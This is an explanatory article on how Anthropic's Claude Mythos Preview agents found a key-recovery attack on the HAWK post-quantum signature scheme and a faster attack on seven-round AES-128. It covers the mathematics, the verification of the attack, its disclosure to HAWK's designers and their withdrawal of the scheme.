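# How Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find new attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES

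## What Anthropic announced, and the cryptography needed to follow it

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptographic algorithms and how much work that would take. One is a faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which was then a candidate for a US standard. The other is a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES-128, which belongs to the most widely used family of ciphers. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the general public, did most of the work of finding each attack.

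*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) is Anthropic's own account of the work. One researcher worked with the model on HAWK, and finding, developing and verifying that attack took about 60 hours. Another researcher built the software in which the model searched for an attack on AES. The model found one in about a week, and two people then spent nearly a month verifying it. Running the model cost roughly $100,000 in API charges for each attack, excluding the researchers' time.

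Neither result required changes to systems in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the AES attack works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. Anthropic called both results substantial research advances, though they differ a good deal in size and in how easily an outsider can check them.

### Flaws in code and flaws in algorithms

A cryptographic algorithm is a mathematical procedure that programmers implement in code. If the procedure is sound but the code has a mistake, such as a missing check, correcting the code solves the problem. A flaw in the algorithm itself is worse, because every program that follows the algorithm correctly has the same weakness. The remedy is to change the algorithm or stop using it.

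In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found weaknesses in some of the world's most popular cryptography libraries, which are shared code that other programs rely on. The bugs were in code for TLS, which protects web traffic; SSH, which protects remote logins; and AES-GCM, a common way of using AES. Some of them would have let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications. All came from programmers' oversights, so the AES-GCM bug was not evidence of a weakness in AES itself. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing software before models of similar ability became widely available.

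The July results concern the mathematics, so researchers have to check them differently from the April bugs. Many of those bugs were errors in handling memory, which a standard testing tool catches with almost no false alarms. No comparable tool exists for checking a new attack on a cipher. If the attack requires little enough computation, researchers can run it in full, as an end-to-end attack, and see whether it recovers a key. Otherwise, they have to follow the argument and test the parts they can.

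### Keys, rounds and the cost of an attack

A digital signature scheme gives its user a private key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. Browsers use such schemes to confirm that they have reached the real website. Everyone can see the public key, so the scheme is secure only if it is hard to compute the private key from it. An attack that finds the private key, or another key that works in its place, is called a key recovery.

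A large enough quantum computer, if someone builds one, would break most signature schemes in use today. Post-quantum schemes rely on other mathematical problems, and HAWK relies on one about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in hundreds of dimensions or more for schemes like HAWK. The same lattice can be described by many different lists of steps, as long as the steps in each list can be combined to reach every point. The lattice is easy to work with if the steps are short and hard if they are long and skewed. HAWK's private key is a convenient description of its lattice, which the public key does not reveal. To recover it, an attacker must solve a version of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which is to find the hidden transformation between two lattices that are otherwise the same. Symmetries of a lattice, called automorphisms, can help with this. For example, a quarter-turn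 is an automorphism of a square grid because it maps the grid onto itself. The attack on HAWK uses an automorphism that nobody had exploited before.

AES is a block cipher that encrypts data in 128-bit blocks, using a key that both parties share. The key determines which scrambled block each input block becomes. AES treats the block as a four-by-four grid of bytes and scrambles it in rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns and adds material derived from the key, except that the last round skips the mixing. A single round provides little security, so AES uses several, and AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has 10.

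Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker of a block cipher can pick messages, called chosen plaintexts, and see their encryptions under the unknown key. Few real attackers have such access on any scale, but a cipher that resists an attacker with that access will also resist one with less.

An attack's work factor is an estimate of the number of basic operations it needs. Cryptographers write it as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the work. For the smallest size of HAWK, Anthropic put the work factor of key recovery at 2^64 before the new attack and 2^38 after it. The old attack therefore needs 2^26, or about 67 million, times as many operations as the new one. If a computer could run the new attack in one hour, it would need more than 7,000 years for the old one.

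For seven-round AES-128, Anthropic reported a speed-up of between 200 and 800 times, depending on how running time is measured. That is about eight to ten doublings, compared with 26 for the small version of HAWK. The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, as did the earlier work it builds on. A machine that encrypted a billion blocks a second would take about 1.3 quadrillion years to produce them.

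### HAWK in the US selection process

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a public selection of post-quantum algorithms since December 2016. By July 2022 it had chosen three signature schemes, two of which rest on lattices with extra algebraic structure. A good attack on structured lattices might have weakened both, so NIST announced that month that it would call for more candidates, and it published the call in September. It received 50 submissions by June 2023, accepted 40 as complete, and kept 14 in October 2024 (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*).

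NIST reduced the field again on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). HAWK was the only one of the nine that used lattices. NIST expected the third round to last about two years. Anthropic wrote that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, which may understate the time, because the public comment period opened in July 2023, nearly three years before the company had its attack.

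HAWK had needed a large performance advantage to get that far. NIST mainly wanted schemes that did not depend on structured lattices, and it required any new lattice scheme to show at least one such advantage over both of the lattice schemes it had already picked. HAWK's designers could point to several. In the smaller of the two sizes they proposed for use, a signature is 555 bytes and a public key is 1,024. Signing and checking are fast. HAWK also needs only whole-number arithmetic, so it can run on cheap chips that lack hardware for floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions. Falcon, its closest relative among the schemes NIST had chosen, uses floating-point arithmetic, which is harder to provide on such chips. Efficiency was therefore the main argument for HAWK, and an attack that forced its designers to double the key size would remove most of that argument.

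Doubts about HAWK were also public. In 2024, Alagic and colleagues wrote for NIST that HAWK's security arguments used elements less well studied than Falcon's, and they encouraged researchers to examine the underlying assumptions further. NIST repeated the request in its May 2026 report, in a passage that the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen later quoted in his talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). This time NIST singled out HAWK's version of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, the area where Anthropic later found its attack.

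HAWK comes in three sizes. The scheme's specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), proposes HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 for use, aimed at the lowest and highest of NIST's five security levels. It includes HAWK-256 only for attackers to practise on. The Hacker News, a security news site, collected Anthropic's estimates for all three.

| Size | Purpose | Work to recover a key, before | After |
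|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | practice target | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | proposed for use, level 1 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | proposed for use, level 5 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The figures for the two larger sizes count logic gate operations, so it is best to compare figures only within a row. Attacks on both sizes remain far out of reach in practice. Anthropic described the attack as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is a little imprecise, since the exponent falls by 28 per cent for HAWK-512 and 41 per cent for HAWK-256. The designers were more exact on the scheme's website, *Hawk*, where they said the attack roughly halves the block size, which is the size of the smaller lattice problems an attacker has to solve during the attack. They withdrew HAWK from the selection the day after the announcement.

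### Why cryptographers attack candidates and weakened ciphers

Publishing a practice target for attackers along with a scheme is useful because nobody knows how to prove outright that a scheme like HAWK is secure. Its designers can prove that certain kinds of break would also solve some mathematical problem, so security against those breaks depends on whether the problem is hard. The evidence that it is hard is largely that capable people have tried to solve it and failed. Leiden University (2026) wrote in an article about the HAWK attack that attempts to break signature schemes are a normal part of research, and that confidence in a scheme grows with the number of attacks it survives.

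An attack does not always end a scheme's candidacy. Much depends on whether the repaired scheme is still worth using. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, was eliminated at a late stage of NIST's earlier selection after researchers broke it completely with an attack that took about an hour on a laptop. During the first round of the newer selection, researchers found an attack on some versions of a signature scheme called SNOVA. Its designers changed the parameters, and researchers then found another attack. Some versions of SNOVA withstood both attacks and still had small public keys, and the scheme was among the nine candidates of May 2026.

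AES is too strong for direct attacks to achieve much. NIST called for candidates in 1997, chose a cipher named Rijndael in 2000, and published it as *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001). NIST (2023) revised the document without making technical changes to the algorithm. Cryptographers have tested AES intensively for a quarter of a century, but knowing only that the full cipher remains unbroken gives little idea of how close anyone has come to breaking it.

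Researchers study reduced-round ciphers to measure how many rounds an attack can break with less computation than trying every key. The remaining rounds are the cipher's safety margin. This work can also produce techniques that might later extend to the full cipher. Researchers had already published attacks on seven rounds of AES-128, so Anthropic's result leaves its safety margin at three rounds. The result reduces the computation needed for a seven-round attack, which is still impractical.

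### Agents, harnesses, tokens and Lean

In both projects Mythos Preview worked as an agent, meaning a copy of the model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a programming environment and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Anthropic calls the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions a harness or scaffold. It can be quite simple. For the April search for bugs, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container, started Anthropic's coding tool there, and gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many agents in parallel on different files and had another agent review the reports. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000, about a fifth of what either of the July attacks cost.

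Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Output tokens are the ones a model writes, including its reasoning, and their number is a common measure of how much work it has done. The AES project used about a billion output tokens.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. It is separate from AI, as Saarinen pointed out in his talk, though language models have made such proofs much easier to write. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to read the theorem to judge whether it describes the real cipher and whether its assumptions are reasonable.

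## The HAWK run: about 60 hours with several agents

### The workers, their tools and their operator

For the HAWK project, Anthropic used a harness similar to Claude Code, its coding tool, in which several agents could work together. Anthropic called these agents workers and did not say how many there were. They worked in a sandbox, where they could run code without affecting anything outside it. They could use Python and the free mathematics package Sage, which can compute with lattices and the unusual number systems HAWK uses. They could also read published cryptography research.

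The researcher who operated the harness came from theoretical computer science and did not specialise in lattices. Someone with that background can probably follow an argument about how much computation an algorithm needs, but is poorly placed to suggest a new line of attack on HAWK. Anthropic described the operator's input as mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas and which software libraries to use when checking claims by computation. The advice about libraries was technical in a sense, since a slow library can make a test impossible to finish, but neither kind of advice supplied an idea about lattices.

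Anthropic's other descriptions are roughly consistent with this. Its message to pqc-forum, the public mailing list for NIST's post-quantum candidates, credited the finding to the model "with minimal technical guidance from people", according to a newsletter from Qtonic Quantum (2026). The technical paper on the attack, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), more cautiously calls most of the mathematical discoveries "AI-assisted" and says that the human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the AI's work. The Hacker News (2026) also listed project direction among the human contributions. That direction had some value, because NIST's requests for more study of HAWK had already marked it as a promising place to look.

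Anthropic published the model's reasoning from the decisive session of the AES project but released nothing similar for HAWK, so outsiders have only the company's short account of how the HAWK run went.

### What the workers could find in the literature

The run began with an extensive literature review. Anthropic did not list what the workers read, but the finished attack depends heavily on van Gent and Pulles (2025), *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*. A preprint of the paper appeared in May 2025, and Pulles presented the work in September at NIST's conference on post-quantum standards.

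HAWK uses the simplest kind of lattice, a square grid like the one on graph paper, extended to 1,024 dimensions for HAWK-512. Recovering the private key amounts to finding the grid's perpendicular axes, which the public key hides. Swapping any two axes or reversing one maps the grid onto itself, so the grid has many symmetries. For HAWK-512, the number of symmetries has more than 2,900 digits. But an attacker who doesn't know the axes has no obvious way to write down most of these symmetries.

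Some symmetries are available to everyone, and van Gent and Pulles call these trivial. Their analysis implies that HAWK-512 has 2,048 of them. Half of those were unknown until 2024, when Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that HAWK's designers had not taken into account. It broke one of the scheme's original security assumptions, which the designers then amended to allow for it. Specialists therefore knew before Anthropic's run that an overlooked symmetry could cause problems for HAWK.

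Van Gent and Pulles worked out how much one more symmetry would help an attacker. If you fold a sheet of squared paper along a diagonal through the grid points, the grid lands on itself. The points on the fold stay where they are, and they form a one-dimensional grid of their own. Similarly, any non-trivial symmetry of HAWK's lattice leads to a smaller lattice with at most half as many dimensions, and a short enough step in the smaller lattice reveals a working private key. By their formula, an attacker who knew such a symmetry for HAWK-512 would have to solve lattice problems in about 257 dimensions. HAWK's designers had estimated 452 dimensions for an attack without one.

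Van Gent and Pulles did not know how to find such a symmetry, and they suspected that finding one was hard. They took their result as evidence for this, because a symmetry would make HAWK's lattice problem much easier and most people believed that problem to be hard. They added that the lattice problem might instead be easier than people assumed. They wrote in their abstract that the work does not affect HAWK's security.

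That was a fair reading in 2025, but it did not rule out an attack. A symmetry that is hard to find is still useful to an attacker if finding it takes less work than it saves.

### An idea that one worker dropped

After the literature review, the workers combined mathematical reasoning with computer experiments. Two of them took up what became the key idea. One prematurely rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to exploit it fully. They kept exchanging messages and eventually agreed that they had an effective attack.

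A lone agent that had rejected the idea might never have returned to it, so the second worker may well have saved the project. It is hard to conclude more from one episode. Anthropic did not report a single-agent run for comparison, or say how often one worker revived an idea another had rejected or how often workers wasted effort on the same dead end.

The agreement between the two workers is also weak evidence that the attack was correct, since both were copies of the same model and could easily share a mistake. Saarinen, who uses AI in his own cryptanalysis, finds it extremely useful to have models from different companies check each other, because their training differs.

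The model then produced much better evidence by writing a test pipeline that runs the attack end to end. The operator might have missed a subtle error in a proof about lattices, but now had test results to judge as well as the argument. The program recovered keys for HAWK-256, which is small enough for it to finish.

### What the run found

HAWK does its arithmetic in a number system larger than the whole numbers. That system has symmetries, which are ways of exchanging some numbers for others that preserve all sums and products. The best-known example is complex conjugation, which exchanges the square root of minus one for its negative. Straznickas and Weis write that all the earlier work of this kind they know of used complex conjugation and no other symmetry of order two, meaning one that returns every number to itself when applied twice. The new attack uses a different symmetry of order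 two, which mathematicians have long known about.

This symmetry of the numbers, combined with the private key, produces a nontrivial symmetry of HAWK's lattice. An attacker does not have the private key, but the paper proves that the missing information is one of the shortest steps in a second lattice, which anyone can compute from the public key and which has half as many dimensions as the original.

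Finding the symmetry is still hard. For HAWK-512 it requires solving lattice problems in up to 257 dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles' method for turning the symmetry into a key also needs at most 257, so finding the symmetry is about as difficult as using it. Together, the two steps take far less computation than the old attack. The run showed that one of HAWK's symmetries can be found with little enough computation to be useful, but not that they are easy to find, which van Gent and Pulles had doubted.

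### Known tools and a missing step

Straznickas and Weis identify the parts of the attack that came from earlier work. In 2023 Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, published an algorithm that finds the hidden axes of a squared-paper lattice by solving problems in about half as many dimensions. Bambury and Nguyen extended the technique in 2024 to lattices that are nearly of that kind. The last part, which recovers the key from the symmetry, comes from van Gent and Pulles. Pulles is also one of HAWK's designers.

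The paper's own contributions are the choice of symmetry, the second lattice, and several proofs that the pieces work together. One of these proofs replaces Ducas's argument that his algorithm always makes progress, which fails on the second lattice because that lattice is only nearly of the squared-paper kind. The paper also replaces the heuristic estimate that van Gent and Pulles used for the cost of their last stage with a proof.

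Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for reviewing the work and especially for advice on attribution, which they say is harder in AI-assisted work. A model trained on a large literature can use someone's idea without recording its source, and an operator from outside the field may not recognise the idea.

Specialists have tended to stress how much was already known. Saarinen told a workshop in August that most of the ingredients were well known to the HAWK team. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent said that in hindsight only one modest step had been missing. Ducas said in the same article that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He thinks a final step is often easier because you know where you want to go, and that finding the right direction is harder. He also noted that a human reached similar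 results later the same week.

These judgements seem right about the mathematics, though they may understate what the run achieved. The step looks modest in hindsight, but nobody published it in the roughly 14 months between van Gent and Pulles's preprint and Anthropic's announcement, even though the preprint's title stated what a symmetry would do and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard. The workers had read widely, could test ideas quickly, and had a second agent to revisit an idea the first had dropped. These strengths suit a problem whose pieces are already in print. The result is weaker evidence that a model can open up a new direction, which Ducas considers harder.

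### Did the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half?

Anthropic's claim that the attack halved HAWK's key strength refers to bits of security, the exponent when the work needed to recover a key is written as a power of 2. By the paper's cautious estimate, the attack reduces that work for HAWK-512 by a factor of 2^42, or more than four trillion. Whether the number of bits halves depends on which of the paper's estimates one uses.

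Both the old attack and the new one repeatedly solve the shortest vector problem, which means finding the shortest step from one lattice point to another. The number of dimensions largely determines how much computation this takes. The table gives Straznickas and Weis's figures, with the old attack to the left of each arrow and the new one to the right.

| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
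| Dimensions of the problems to solve | 211 → 129 | 452 → 257 | 940 → 513 |
| Cost of one problem, Core-SVP rule | 2^62 → 2^38 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^274 → 2^150 |
| Cost of one problem, logic gates | 2^74 → 2^52 | 2^141 → 2^86 | 2^278 → 2^158 |
| Whole attack, logic gates, upper bound | not given | 2^150 → 2^108 | 2^288 → 2^182 |
| Whole attack, logic gates, heuristic | not given | 2^150 → 2^80.8 | 2^288 → 2^146.5 |

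The dimension falls to 57 per cent of its old value for HAWK-512 and to 55 per cent for HAWK-1024. The ratio would approach one half for ever larger versions of HAWK, so the term "halving" applies most directly to the attack's effect on the dimension.

Core-SVP is a rule of thumb that estimates the work needed to solve a shortest vector problem in d dimensions as 2^(0.292 × d). It reflects how fast the work grows with d but leaves out nearly everything else. The more detailed gate model estimates how many elementary logic operations the search would take and accounts for a known trick that lets a solver work in fewer dimensions than the problem has. For example, a problem in 257 dimensions needs a search in only 224.

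An attacker has to solve many such problems. The new attack reduces the work for each one by a factor of 2^55 in the gate model, but the paper's estimate allows for about 2^22 problems, compared with the 2^9 that HAWK's designers counted for the old attack. This increase cancels 2^13 of the gain, so the total work for HAWK-512 falls by a factor of 2^42, to 2^108.

That comparison favors the old attack. The designers used a lower bound for the number of problems in the old attack, which is prudent when estimating the security of one's own scheme, while Straznickas and Weis used a proven upper bound for the new one. Their proof covers the number of problems and their dimension, but both estimates take the work per problem from the gate model. Neither total includes the work of moving data in and out of memory, which could be large for searches of this size.

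Straznickas and Weis also made a heuristic estimate with the methods HAWK's designers had used to assess the scheme, which assume that the lattice behaves typically. Under that assumption, the problems shrink further, to 205 dimensions for HAWK-512 and 432 for HAWK-1024, and the attacker needs to solve far fewer of them. The total work is about 2^81 for HAWK-512 and 2^146 for HAWK-1024, so the exponents are 54 and 51 per cent of their previous values.

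On this estimate, "half" is a good description. The estimate could be off because the designers had calibrated the method on HAWK's original lattice, and nobody had calibrated it on the new one. The paper puts the likely error at about ten dimensions either way, or 2.4 bits, which would hardly affect the comparison. Anthropic's phrase therefore agrees with the heuristic estimate and the trend in the dimensions, but it overstates the proven result, which reduces the exponent by 37 per cent for HAWK-1024 and by less for HAWK-512.

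By the heuristic figures, HAWK-1024 under the new attack, at about 2^146, is slightly weaker than HAWK-512 was supposed to be under the old one, at 2^150. Users who wanted roughly the security originally promised for HAWK-512 would therefore have to move to HAWK-1024. This fits Anthropic's remark that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to give the same level of security.

### Three pairs of numbers for HAWK-256

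For the practice size, Anthropic's announcement says that the work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. The paper gives a drop from 2^62 to 2^38 by the Core-SVP rule and from 2^74 to 2^52 in logic gates. The two documents measure the work in different units, so they do not conflict about the attack itself.

The 2^38 is clearly the Core-SVP figure, because 0.292 times 129 is about 38. The same rule gives about 2^62 for the old attack's 211 dimensions, so the announcement's 2^64 must come from somewhere else. Anthropic did not say where. It may be a nominal target for the practice size, since 64 is half of 128, the number of bits people usually associate with NIST's lowest security level. If so, the announcement compared a design target with a calculated cost.

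The size of the speed-up depends on this choice. It is about 17 million times if both sides of the comparison use the Core-SVP rule, about 4 million times if both use gate counts, and 67 million times by the announcement's figures. Any of the three is large enough to let a single server complete an attack that would otherwise need a very large amount of computation.

These figures don't measure running time. An ordinary processor core can execute 2^38 simple instructions in a few minutes, but Anthropic's program takes a few hours on a server with 96 cores. The "operations" in the Core-SVP rule are much larger than machine instructions, and the rule counts the operations for only one shortest vector problem. The HAWK-512 figure comparable to HAWK-256's 2^38 is 2^75, which is also the Core-SVP estimate for one problem.

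### Where the attack stops

The attack still takes exponential time. Under the Core-SVP rule, doubling the size of HAWK from 512 to 1024 squares the work needed to solve one problem, from 2^75 to 2^150. If the attack ran in polynomial time, doubling the size would only multiply the work by a roughly constant factor, and the designers could not have restored security with a moderately larger key. Larger keys do restore security against Anthropic's attack, but they make HAWK less efficient.

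The attack also does not carry over to Falcon. The attack needs the lengths of the private steps and the angles between them, which HAWK's public key records. Falcon resembles HAWK superficially, but its security has different foundations, as Saarinen pointed out. Anthropic said that the attack does not affect the other signature candidates or lattice cryptography in general.

The attack may also work on some schemes closer to HAWK. It needs a number system with a second symmetry of order two besides complex conjugation. Straznickas and Weis worked out which number systems in HAWK's family have one. Those built from a power of a single odd prime, or twice such a power, do not, so the attack fails there. The paper's main proof covers only the kind HAWK uses, built from powers of two, but Straznickas and Weis expect the attack to work on many of the others.

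A new number system would not have restored HAWK's full strength. Straznickas and Weis found that a weaker form of the attack works with complex conjugation alone, a symmetry that all these number systems have and that earlier researchers had already used. By their heuristic estimate, this form reduces the dimensions of the problems to about 72 per cent of the original.

The attack might also improve. Straznickas and Weis report one attempt to halve the dimensions a second time, which failed because the algorithm gets stuck before reaching the answer. The second lattice has additional algebraic structure that their attack does not use, and they leave open whether using that structure could reduce the dimensions further.

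## Checking the HAWK attack and telling HAWK's designers

### Recovered keys

Straznickas and Weis turned the attack into a program and ran it on two HAWK-256 public keys made with the official key generator from HAWK's submission to NIST. The program found a working private key for each public key within a few hours on one 96-core server. They report that every attempt succeeded.

To check a key, the program signs a message with it and runs HAWK's official verification code on the signature, using the original public key. Mythos Preview had both found the attack and written the test pipeline, so the same misunderstanding of HAWK could have affected both and let a faulty attack pass. The official code guards against this because HAWK's designers wrote it before the attack existed. A key that passes this check can forge signatures, and finding one by chance is practically impossible.

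HAWK stores a private key as a compact seed, which is 96 bytes long for HAWK-256, and expands it when needed. According to The Hacker News, the program produces 592 bytes of expanded signing material that does the same job, rather than the seed itself. Every HAWK public key has many private keys that work equally well. Straznickas and Weis ran the attack twice on one of their public keys and got two different private keys, both of which passed the official check.

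Although two public keys is a small sample, there is no obvious reason to think that these two were unusually easy to attack. The paper proves that the second lattice, which the attacker searches for the hidden symmetry, has the same shape for every key of a given size, however the owner generated the key.

### Smaller trials

Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack on scaled-down versions of HAWK. The attack worked at every size they tried, but these results are weaker evidence about HAWK than the HAWK-256 recoveries, because the versions are too small to serve even as practice targets and the keys came from a generator the researchers had rewritten. The last row of the table gives the expected running time that The Hacker News reported for the released program.

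| Size | Key generator | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | rewritten | one core | 0.7 seconds |
| 32 | rewritten | one core | 1.4 seconds |
| 64 | rewritten | one core | 19 seconds |
| 128 | rewritten | one core | 8.6 minutes |
| 256 | official | 96 cores | about 3 hours 42 minutes |

Each doubling of the size multiplies the time by a larger factor than the one before. Going from 32 to 64 multiplies it by about 14, and going from 64 to 128 by about 27. Going from 128 to 256 multiplies the total processor time by roughly 2,500, partly because HAWK-256 needed a heavy search that the smaller sizes did not. The numbers are too few and too mixed to fit a curve to, but they look like what an exponential-time attack would produce.

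A separate script tests the paper's lemmas, the smaller results used to prove the main theorem. It takes a random key at sizes up to 32 and checks the statements about the second lattice exactly. For example, according to the proof, that lattice has 34 shortest steps at size 32, and the script checks this by listing them all. A test at size 32 can't establish a statement about size 512, but it would expose many ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a miscounted dimension. Such mistakes are a real danger when people outside a field check a long argument produced by a model.

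### Where the program differs from the theorem

The theorem in the paper describes an algorithm that always finds a key if it has a solver that always finds the shortest step in a lattice. The program uses faster methods that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. Its largest search for HAWK-256 had 118 dimensions, fewer than the 129 the theorem allows for. The program also takes two shortcuts in the final stage, where it turns the symmetry into a key. Straznickas and Weis say they make no provable claim for the method they used to finish the recovery.

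None of this casts doubt on the recovered keys, because if one of the heuristics had failed, the program would have ended without a key or with one that the official code rejected.

The runs are good evidence that the overlooked symmetry is real, that an attacker can find it from the public key, and that it leads to a private key, but they do not test the paper's upper bound on the number of searches, because the program never executes the algorithm that the bound applies to.

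Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512. By the paper's gate counts, one search at the dimension proved for HAWK-512 takes about 17 billion times as much work as one for HAWK-256, so nobody could have tested the attack on HAWK-512 by running the program for longer.

The claims about HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 therefore depend on the proof and the estimates of the computation required, and the HAWK-256 recoveries support them. For the decision about HAWK's future, having competent people read the proof mattered more than having someone repeat the run.

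### The released code and who has run it

Anthropic published the program with the paper. One command runs the whole attack, which saves its progress after each stage and ends with the signature check. The Hacker News found that the release includes the two public keys Anthropic attacked and that the program can also generate new ones. The program accepts only HAWK-256 keys.

The program can generate new keys, so someone who doubts the result can create a fresh pair, keep the private key elsewhere, and see whether the attack finds a working key from the public key alone. A published pair would prove little, since anyone can generate both keys together.

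The cryptographer Matthew Green made much the same point on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), the day after the announcement. He wrote that an attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to check, because you can send people the code and let them see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. Green had been testing AI models on research questions himself and found them better at producing convincing but misleading results than real ones, which would make a working program much stronger evidence than a persuasive write-up.

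No outsider seems to have published a rerun, which is a little surprising. The Hacker News looked for an independent reproduction on 29 July and found none. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), an analysis dated 8 August, reported that no third party had publicly reproduced the full attack, and no reproduction appears to have come out since. Expense is unlikely to be the reason, since a run takes one large server for an afternoon. People probably lost interest because HAWK's designers had accepted the attack and withdrawn the scheme, so a successful rerun would only have confirmed what cryptographers already believed.

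All the published HAWK-256 recoveries come from Anthropic, which leaves a gap in the public record, though probably not an important one. Anyone could expose a false claim by running the code. HAWK's designers had the best reason to do so, and they had the attack for weeks before the public saw it.

### The private review

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, between four and eight weeks before its publication on 28 July. Anthropic did not say which day in June.

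According to the paper, Thomas Pornin, one of the ten people who wrote HAWK's specification, and the rest of the HAWK team reviewed the work. The team was well suited to review the attack because it borrows methods from two of its members, Ducas and Pulles. They could compare the borrowed parts with their own work, which left the new step in the middle as the main thing to check.

HAWK's designers also had a strong reason to find a mistake, because an error in the attack would have saved a scheme first published in 2022. Agreement from people with that much at stake is stronger evidence that an attack works than agreement from a neutral reader.

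How the team checked the attack is less clear. Anthropic's forum announcement thanked them for their feedback and for helping to verify the result but, as The Hacker News noticed, did not say whether they had read the proof, run the program, or done both. In the withdrawal notice, the team wrote that they had confirmed the attack's effect on the block size. This suggests that they checked the mathematics, because running the program on HAWK-256 would not have been enough to confirm that effect for the larger sizes.

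Some of the team's feedback concerned credit for parts of the attack. The published abstract lists Ducas's algorithm and van Gent and Pulles's method as components, but neither Anthropic nor the team has said which credits the review added or changed. Private review works well for this kind of correction, because if the published paper had presented a designer's algorithm as the model's discovery, the first days of public discussion would probably have been about that mistake.

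Anthropic says it also consulted academics about whether its findings were valid and gave advance copies to partners in the US government and in industry. It did not name any of the academics or partners, or say whether NIST, the government agency running the selection, received a copy. It also did not report that any of these partners had checked the attack, so the advance copies are not further evidence that it works.

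Advance notice usually gives people time to repair their systems before attackers learn of a weakness, but nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no systems to repair. Anthropic said its conversations with partners were about the implications of the research. It also wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model finds an attack that matters for systems in use. Anthropic's next large disclosure, in November, came somewhat closer to that situation because it included a theoretical quantum attack relevant to encryption standards, as Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026).

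### The public announcement and Apon's reply

Stephen Weis posted the attack to pqc-forum on 28 July, when Anthropic released its account, the paper and the code. The post gave new estimates of how much work the attack takes against the two larger sizes and reported the HAWK-256 key recovery.

The fullest account of the thread is in the newsletter from Qtonic Quantum, which sells assessments of companies' cryptography. The newsletter's advice leads to a sales pitch, but it cites the thread for the times and events it reports.

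By that account, the first outside confirmation came within about five hours, when Daniel Apon replied that the mathematics checked out. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, an article updated in May 2026, identifies Apon as director of cryptography at the defence company Anduril Industries and a former NIST cryptographer.

The same article shows that Apon examines such claims critically. Roughly two months before Anthropic's announcement, Apon was one of two experts who found fatal flaws in a paper that claimed to break several lattice schemes, including HAWK. Apon looked at the part about ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys, and noticed that the quantity the attack was meant to find would be the same whatever the secret was, so finding it could not reveal the secret.

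Five hours is enough time for a specialist to follow the paper's central argument, though perhaps not every appendix. It is also enough to run the program, going by its expected running time. But Apon's reply was about the mathematics, and Qtonic Quantum does not report that anyone in the thread had rerun the attack.

Accounts differ on when the replies began. The Hacker News, in an article describing the situation as of 29 July, said the thread had no replies when it checked. Qtonic Quantum dates Apon's reply to the evening of 28 July. Both could be right, because that evening in America was already 29 July in much of the world, and a reporter could have checked the thread shortly before the reply arrived.

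People close to HAWK have since publicly accepted the attack. Ducas said in the Leiden University article, "This time, an attack succeeded," and neither he nor van Gent expressed doubt about the proof.

### Why the designers withdrew HAWK

The HAWK team withdrew the scheme on the morning of 29 July, roughly 17 hours after Weis's post. According to a summary of the notice that The Hacker News added to its article, the team had considered the straightforward repairs, doubling HAWK's parameters or moving to modules of higher rank, and concluded that either would make the scheme uncompetitive.

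Doubling the parameters means using a larger version of the same design. The alternative is to raise the rank. A HAWK private key is a two-by-two table whose entries come from the scheme's number system, and a higher-rank version would use a bigger table, such as three by three. An attacker would have more dimensions to deal with, but honest users would also have more data to store and more arithmetic to do.

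Someone in the forum thread pointed out that little of HAWK's size advantage would be left. A user who wanted the security originally promised for HAWK-512 would now need HAWK-1024, whose public key and signature together are about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of a lattice signature scheme that NIST had already standardised.

Qtonic Quantum instead took the comparison to show that HAWK was already marginal and that the attack was only the immediate cause of its withdrawal. That seems wrong. Before the attack, HAWK-1024 was aimed at NIST's highest security level and ML-DSA-44 at one of the lower ones, so equal sizes would have favored HAWK. NIST did not treat HAWK as marginal either. In its May report, which Saarinen quotes, NIST said it had selected HAWK for the third round because of its strong performance and its use of whole-number arithmetic.

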